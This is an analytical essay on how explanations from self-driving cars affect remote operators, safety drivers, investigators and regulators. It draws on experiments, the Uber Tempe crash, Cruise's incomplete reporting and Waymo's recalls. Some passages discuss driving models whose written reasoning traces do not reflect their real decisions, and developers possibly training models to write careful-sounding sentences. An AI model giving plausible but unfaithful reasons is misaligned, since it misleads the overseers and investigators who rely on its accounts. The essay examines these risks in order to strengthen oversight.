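Drivers took over in 186 of 218 recorded events, or about 85%. The type of display had no significant effect on that rate, but daylight and hazards visible from the start made a large difference. The displays did change how drivers rated their awareness and trust. Drivers who saw only boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than drivers without a display, on a scale that ran up to 7. Trust ratings ranged from 0 to 91, and the planned path alone raised them by 15.5 points, while the path with boxes raised them by 20.8.

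People gave those trust ratings right after events in which the car had failed. A display that increases trust in a failing car without clearly increasing takeovers is a poor trade-off for a supervisor. But the results don't prove harm, since takeovers did not significantly fall.

Wang and colleagues argue that the displays help indirectly by raising drivers' awareness, which was associated with more successful takeovers. But drivers rated their own awareness after each event, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian is likely to feel that they were alert. The study's failure to find an effect of the display is also only weak evidence that there is none, because with 12 drivers for each display, the researchers put their chance of detecting a medium-sized effect at 43%.

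A takeover counted as successful once the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake past a tenth of its travel. The simulator then paused, so the study did not test whether the manoeuvre would have avoided the collision. The 85% is an estimate of $H$. It excludes takeovers at other times, which counted as errors, so it can't show whether a display also led drivers to take over unnecessarily more often.

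### A timer, a colour and a short reason

Remote operators face the reverse problem, since most of the stopped cars they see don't need their help. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), 24 people watched videos from three, five, seven or nine cars at once in 15-minute trials. They had to spot any car that was stuck and call another operator to deal with it.

Each video came with three aids: a timer that counted how long the car had stood still, a border that turned amber after ten seconds, and a line of text that gave a reason, such as "Stopped In Congestion". The text added "Assistance Needed" when the car had decided it needed help. This is the only operator experiment here that directly supplies the car's reasons, though in a very short form, and also measures interventions.

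The researchers removed the amber alert from some of the last events in each trial. Participants then called for help more often, although the researchers had expected them to miss more stuck cars. The increase was statistically significant both for cars that were meant to prompt a call and for cars that only needed time. The alert therefore lowered both $H$ and $F$. Bogg and Birrell call it a double-edged sword, and think it calmed an urge to act by making the car seem aware of its situation.

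There are other possible explanations. The events without an alert always came at the end of a trial, when participants had been watching for nearly a quarter of an hour. The missing colour change may itself have looked like a fault, because participants had learned to expect it.

The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (correlation 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary calls involved passengers getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. Participants said they had no news of how it was going, and one eventually began to suspect a malfunction. An updated message could probably have prevented many of these calls while adding little reading time.

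The text seems to have had the strongest influence. When it included a request for help, participants helped 92% of the time, and when it didn't, they held back 94% of the time. Bogg and Birrell conclude that text explanations are essential for remote operators, but the experiment can't establish that, because every participant had the text throughout.

It is also unclear how much of the agreement was justified. Most stops needed no help, so operators were usually right not to intervene, regardless of the explanation. The worrying case is a car that is stuck but has not asked for help. The car behind the van would report "Stopped In Congestion" if it had mistaken the van for traffic, and an operator watching nine cars would have good reason to believe the report.

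### Boxes, commands and vibrations

Other interfaces for remote staff mostly improve their view of the street. In *Evaluation of Different HMIs to Improve Operator Hazard Perception and User Experience*, Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner (2024) showed 37 people 15 real street videos each at a remote-driving station for shuttles. Some videos had boxes round possible hazards, and some added a warning sign. The hazards included people who behaved as if they were about to step into the road, people who appeared suddenly, and clues such as an unattended pram.

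The boxes lowered the rated difficulty of the task from 2.74 to 2.18 on a 7-point scale, and the warning sign added nothing. Ratings of how critical the situations were did not change significantly. People identified somewhat more hazards with the boxes, mainly in the videos with clues. However, six participants found the boxes on clues such as an empty pram or a parked bicycle misleading, and seven did not see why these objects should be hazards. In these cases the box showed only where to look, and people also needed to be told that a child might be hidden nearby.

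Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, designed an interface for remote assistants who give commands such as "Bypass from Left". It circles the obstacle, draws the car's projected path and offers a short menu of commands suited to the problem. Thirteen of the 14 experts who tried the prototype considered such commands realistic and desirable. The sessions tested usability on three prepared scenarios but did not measure how often an assistant would choose the right command in an unfamiliar one.

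The design assumes that the car usually knows why it needs help. When it doesn't, the assistant can open a full list of commands. But if the car behind the van has misdiagnosed the situation, the short menu would be based on the same mistake, and "Bypass from Left" might not be on it. To remedy this, the prototype lets the assistant select an object in the scene and correct its description, for example by marking the van as a static obstacle.

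Some experiments concern only how people guide or drive the cars, not how they learn why a car has stopped. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of directing cars past roadworks, with 23 people handling up to four requests at once. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), 18 people drove full-size vehicles remotely round an obstacle course with different displays, including a bird's-eye view.

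An experiment on hazard monitoring shows how much rated awareness can differ from what an operator needs. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated car and drone. Up to three other vehicles approached, and participants reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order. They used camera views, a vest that vibrated on the side each vehicle was approaching from, or both.

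Participants then rated ten aspects of their awareness. The standard score adds up their ratings and subtracts those for the demands of the situation:

$$\text{SA} = \sum U + \sum S - \sum D.$$

Here $U$ stands for understanding, $S$ for the attention people felt they had available and $D$ for the demands on it. For the car, the average score was 21.3 with cameras alone, 23.7 with the vest alone and 25.5 with both. Rated workload, which includes mental effort and time pressure, hardly changed.

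People who had only the vest, with the screens off and no view of the road, rated their awareness higher than people with four camera views. That makes sense, because the vest signalled exactly what they had to report, but they would not have known whether a cyclist or a lorry was coming. Wang and colleagues analysed the ratings, not how many reports were correct, and they cite earlier work in which this questionnaire tracked people's confidence more closely than the accuracy of their knowledge.

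### Reasons or only status?

| Study | People | What they received | Reason for the car's action | Correct intervention measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | 64 | Spoken action, reason or both | Yes | No |
| Omeiza and colleagues | 39 | Vague or specific speech | Yes | No |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 232 | Accurate or wrong messages | Yes | No |
| Molaei and colleagues | 83 | Written account, chatbot or both | Yes | No |
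| Wang and colleagues, silent failures | 48 | Boxes, planned path or both | No | Needed takeovers only |
| Bogg and Birrell | 24 | Timer, colour and short text | Yes, in a few words | Yes |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | 37 | Boxes and warning signs | No | No |
| Tener and Lanir | 14 | Marked obstacle and commands | The obstacle only | No |
| Wang and colleagues, hazard monitoring | 18 | Cameras and vibrations | No | No |

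Few recent experiments measure whether people intervene correctly, and neither of the two listed here varied the reason the car gave for its decisions. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) models how people choose between taking over and accepting the car's suggestion. In one of its experiments, the researchers varied the system's accuracy and told 54 people how accurate it was before they made their choices on a keyboard in a simulator.

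Researchers also wrote or edited the messages in most of these studies. None of the nine tested text from a driving model that writes its own reasoning, such as Alpamayo 1.5 or ORION.

### Could a fluent reason make a supervisor less careful?

Overreliance means accepting the car's decision when the evidence suggests the overseer should intervene. A fluent explanation could encourage this. A long stop is a sign of trouble, but an overseer may dismiss it if the car gives a plausible reason for waiting. That reason is less reassuring the more often the model would give an equally plausible one when the car was stuck.

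Suppose 20% of long stops need help, and the model gives a sensible reason in 95% of the stops that don't need help and 90% of those that do. These numbers are invented. Once the operator has read a sensible reason, the chance that the car needs help is

$$\frac{0.2 \cdot 0.9}{0.2 \cdot 0.9 + 0.8 \cdot 0.95} \approx 0.19,$$

so the text has told them almost nothing. But an operator who assumes that a stuck car would give a sensible reason only 10% of the time would calculate 0.03, and reasonably leave the car alone. The error lies in the operator's belief about the model, and reading the sentence more carefully would not correct it.

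Several findings support the worry that explanations can lead people to trust a car that is making mistakes. In the Oxford study, people felt about as safe with vague explanations that hid every perception error as with specific explanations that were nearly all correct. Showing the planned path on the head-up display was associated with higher trust in a car that was failing. Participants watching several cars mostly did what the explanations implied. Kaufman and colleagues also cite research by Cabitza and colleagues on another kind of AI system, which found that non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway.

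However, when people could see that an explanation was wrong, they became much less willing to rely on the car, even though it was driving well. Obvious errors in explanations are therefore more likely to cause needless interventions than missed ones. In the CW-Net study, explanations also made people doubt a mistaken belief about the car. No experiment described here has shown that giving a reason makes people miss an intervention they would otherwise have made.

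But the errors in these experiments were visible, such as a pedestrian described as a cyclist. An explanation can also describe the street accurately without giving the car's actual reason for acting. Suppose the car behind the van says it is waiting for a cyclist, and there is a cyclist, but the car would have stayed there even if the lane had been empty. An operator who checks the explanation against the video will find nothing wrong. The checking that protected people in the study by Kaufman and colleagues would make this operator more confident.

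Workload probably adds to the risk, because Waymo assesses its remote agents partly on handling time, and accepting a plausible reason takes less time than looking for another. A shorter message would save reading time but leave out details that might expose a mistake. Kaufman (2025), in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, concludes from work on an AI coach for racing drivers that messages should suit the task and the limits of the person's attention. For a remote operator, that may mean a few words at first, with the video and the object list one click away.

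Bogg and Birrell recommend that the car confirm when all is well and show no message when it is unsure. This would reduce false reassurance when the car detects its own uncertainty. The approach would not help with the van, because a car that had classed the van as traffic with high confidence would still send the confirmation.

A direct test would compare three groups of operators. One group would see no text, another would see a reason that intervention tests have shown to affect the car's plan, and the third would see an equally accurate description of the scene that had no effect on the plan. Some of the cars would need help and others would not, and the researchers would compare $H$ and $F$ across the groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in $H$ from 0.9 to 0.8, they would need about 200 independent events requiring help in each group. The silent-failure experiment had 218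 such events across all four of its displays.

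## What do investigators and regulators get after an incident?

An investigator has far more time than a remote operator, but has to work from what the car stored and what the company hands over. Most of this is a record of the data the software took in and the results it computed. An explanation adds a claim about cause. For the stopped car, the record might show that the software classed the van as queueing, with a probability of 0.7, and planned to stay still. The explanation "It waited because it took the van for traffic" also implies that the car would have pulled out if the software had classed the van as parked. To establish that, the investigator has to know how the planner uses the classes, or rerun the software with the van classed as parked.

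### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a modular system and a safety driver at the wheel. The NTSB's 2019 crash report shows how the software classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
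| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Investigators could explain this sequence because they also knew how the software worked. It discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's classification changed, so after each change it had no earlier positions to work out her movement from. When the classification briefly stayed the same, the software treated her as travelling along the lane, as a vehicle or cyclist would. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing.

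The software finally predicted that the pedestrian would be in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for a full second, as Uber had designed it to do because of false alarms. The car hit her at about 63 km/h.

The timings also show when the car could still have stopped. It was travelling at about 71 km/h, or 19.7 metres per second, and Uber's software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is roughly

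$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.7^2}{2 \cdot 7} \approx 28\ \text{m}.$$

The car was about 50 metres away when the software first classed the woman as a bicycle, and about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact. A correct prediction at 50 metres would have left room to stop, but at 22 metres braking could only have reduced the speed of the collision.

The sequence doesn't show why the classifier kept changing its output, and the object log doesn't contain the probable cause the NTSB identified, which was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road. A cabin camera showed her repeatedly looking down, and a streaming service's records showed that a television programme was playing on her phone. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

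Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months before the crash. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking active, and the car avoided the collision in 17. The simulations gave investigators a counterfactual explanation that they could not have obtained from the log.

### What Cruise told regulators

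On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, because its software had classified the impact as a side collision and did not detect that she was underneath. The car's data was good enough for engineers to work this out later, but regulators did not get the full account promptly.

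Cruise met the California DMV the next day and played a video without mentioning the dragging. According to the DMV, the video ended when the car first stopped. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had meant to show what happened through the video instead of describing it, and that a poor internet connection had interfered with the video.

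Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle recalls. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate settlement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report.

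### What the rules require

Regulators can ask for three kinds of information. Event data show what happened around a crash. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. An explanation of a decision gives the reason for a particular action.

In the United States, a standing order that NHTSA amended in June 2025 requires companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving within five days and many lesser ones monthly. The form covers details such as location, speed and injuries, and includes a written narrative that the company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. Companies must also report safety defects, describing the fault and giving a chronology of how they identified it. Neither kind of report has to include a safety case or the software's object tracks.

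California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which the state adopted in April 2026, requires a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The company must keep the data for three years in a read-only format that a commercially available tool can retrieve. It must also submit a safety case covering the software's intended behaviour, its AI, cybersecurity and operations.

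The earlier rules also required applicants to submit "a full description of the cause of each collision" during testing if the collision had injured someone or caused more than $1,000 of damage. The new text appears to drop that clause and requires copies of the federal crash reports instead. Truck companies that submit a summary of tests in other states must still describe everything that contributed to each system failure. The DMV can also ask questions, and it can suspend a permit if a company doesn't answer or submits misleading information, which would suit a case like Cruise's.

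Many countries base their vehicle approvals on UN regulations. Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically while a driver remains available to take over. It requires a recorder that stores the time of events such as activation, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre or a detected collision. When applicable, the recorder also stores a reason for the event from a fixed list, such as a system failure. Investigators can learn from these codes why the automation handed over control, but not why the car steered or braked as it did.

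A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. If adopted then, it could take effect in early 2027 at the earliest under the usual procedure. The draft would require a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, recorded data and reports on how the vehicles perform in service.

In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates inspectors who will investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame, and who can require people to provide information. A company that withholds safety information or gives false safety information can commit a crime, and the offence is more serious if someone later dies or is badly hurt. The Act leaves most technical requirements to later regulations, and the government aims to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

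The European Union requires new cars to have a recorder for basic crash data such as speed and braking. For fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 also requires safety documentation, reports on vehicles in service and an event log that includes requests to a remote operator and the operator's inputs. In an incident like the one with the school bus in Austin, that log would preserve both the car's request and the operator's wrong answer.

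The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but that right doesn't cover driving, because the Act leaves vehicles mostly to vehicle law. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, may be more useful. Under the directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and, where proportionate, to present it in an easily understandable way. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can rebut that presumption.

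| Rules | Event data | Safety case | Explanation of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal reports | Crash details, but no raw log | No | Only a narrative or a description of a defect |
| California | 30 seconds of sensor data | Yes | Not routinely, but the DMV can ask questions |
| UN Regulation 157 | Times of events and reasons for handovers | Safety documentation | No |
| UN draft on automated driving | Yes | Yes | No |
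| UK Act | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Inspectors can require information |
| EU | Yes | Safety documentation | A court can order understandable evidence |

None of these rules routinely makes a company explain why its car took a particular action.

### Waymo's closed-lane recalls

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo first recalled vehicles over this problem in June. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, the company wrote that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone.

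A car that doesn't recognize a construction zone has a perception problem, while a car that recognizes one and enters anyway has a planning problem. A log like the one Uber's car kept should show which problem each of the seven cars had. Waymo doesn't separate the two in the report, and it left the field for the cause blank. Its remedy addressed both, with better recognition, different priorities and lower speeds wherever the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Fixing both was sensible, but nobody outside the company can tell from the report which problem was more common.

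All of Waymo's driverless cars had the new software by 29 June, but they kept entering closed lanes. Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, for 4,488 vehicles. The recall papers list eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. It credits these words to the DMV but links them to the recall report. The words describe the behaviour more than they explain it, since they give no reason for the poor recognition.

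Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, so it matters whether the last three incidents came before or after that date. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the entry of three cars into a closure near Burlingame to 5 November, before the update. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, puts it in the previous week, which fits the date in the recall papers. If the later date is right, the update failed within three days.

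California's public account of its freeway restriction, which took effect on 11 November, also describes behaviour. A DMV spokesman told KQED that "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment posed an imminent hazard. He also cited a Waymo car that appeared to try to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars slow the traffic behind them.

The DMV could restrict Waymo's permit without first establishing a cause, because its rules allow an immediate restriction once it finds an imminent hazard. To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must submit data describing how it has dealt with the deficiencies. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

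Test results are the right kind of evidence for a regulator who needs to know whether the cars will repeat the mistake, but they are more convincing when the cause is known. For example, if the cars miss cones only when other vehicles partly hide them, a thousand successful passes along clearly visible cones would prove little.

The explanation for Waymo's other November recall is more specific. The recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer directing traffic, but something then temporarily hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). This suggests that the car stopped following the officer's instruction once it lost sight of the officer. Engineers can recreate that situation and test the repair, which Waymo completed on 6 November.

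A description of behaviour may not be enough to show that a remedy works. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The company had already updated the software. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA is now examining whether that update failed, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

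### What an end-to-end model would leave behind

If the car in Tempe had used an end-to-end model, its log might have held sensor data, the car's movements and its planned trajectories. Investigators could have seen that the trajectories continued straight ahead for too long. But they would have had no record of the system changing how it classified the pedestrian, and so no obvious sign that it had lost her tracking history.

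Instead, they would have had to experiment:

1. Rerun the model on the stored data and check that it plans the same trajectories.
2. Erase Herzberg and her bicycle from the images and see whether the trajectory changes.
3. Use a probe to check whether the model's internal numbers registered a person at all.
4. Change one thing at a time, such as the lighting or the bicycle, and see whether the car brakes.

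The last step could show what confused the software, which the Tempe log does not. For that purpose, a model that investigators can rerun may be more useful than a list of its outputs.

Rerunning the model after an incident requires the exact model, its memory of earlier moments, any random seed, and sensor data of the same quality the model received. California's recorder requirement covers sensor data but not the model. Regulation 157 requires the software version to be identifiable, which helps only if the company has kept a working copy. Waymo replaced the software on its driverless cars in two weeks in June, so the version that made a mistake may soon no longer be running on any car. Investigators would probably also need the company's engineers and computers to run it.

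If the model also produced an object list, its log could look just like the Tempe table even if its planner never used the list, as PARA-Drive's does not.

### Should a stored reasoning trace count as evidence?

A trace is good evidence of what the model wrote at a given moment. Suppose a car in the same situation had written "road clear, keep speed" 2.6 seconds before the impact, with Herzberg in view of its cameras. An investigator could conclude that the description left her out, but not yet that the planner had missed her or that the sentence had kept the car from braking, because experiments have shown that a trace may not reflect the decision.

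Investigators could run an intervention test on the crash, replacing the original sentence with "person crossing, brake". If the car now brakes, but does not brake when given a paraphrase of the original sentence, the text's omission of the pedestrian probably contributed to the crash. If the replacement changes nothing, correcting the text alone would not have prevented the crash.

There is a case for excluding traces that nobody has tested in this way, since a fluent reason could sway an inspector or a jury more than it should. That concern is a weaker reason not to store them. A model that writes ten 30-word traces a second produces 300 traces in the 30 seconds that California's recorder covers. They total about 9,000 words, or some 50 kilobytes, far less than the camera images. The full set would also show whether the model's output kept changing, as that of Uber's classifier did.

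The recorder should store the traces automatically and in read-only form, because regulators have good reason, since the Cruise case, not to rely on a company's selection or summary of the evidence.

Giving traces legal weight could also change what developers build. A company might train its model to write sentences that sound careful, or switch to one that reasons in numbers and leaves no text to disclose. A rule requiring companies to preserve the model and its inputs, even if the model writes no text, would weaken both incentives.
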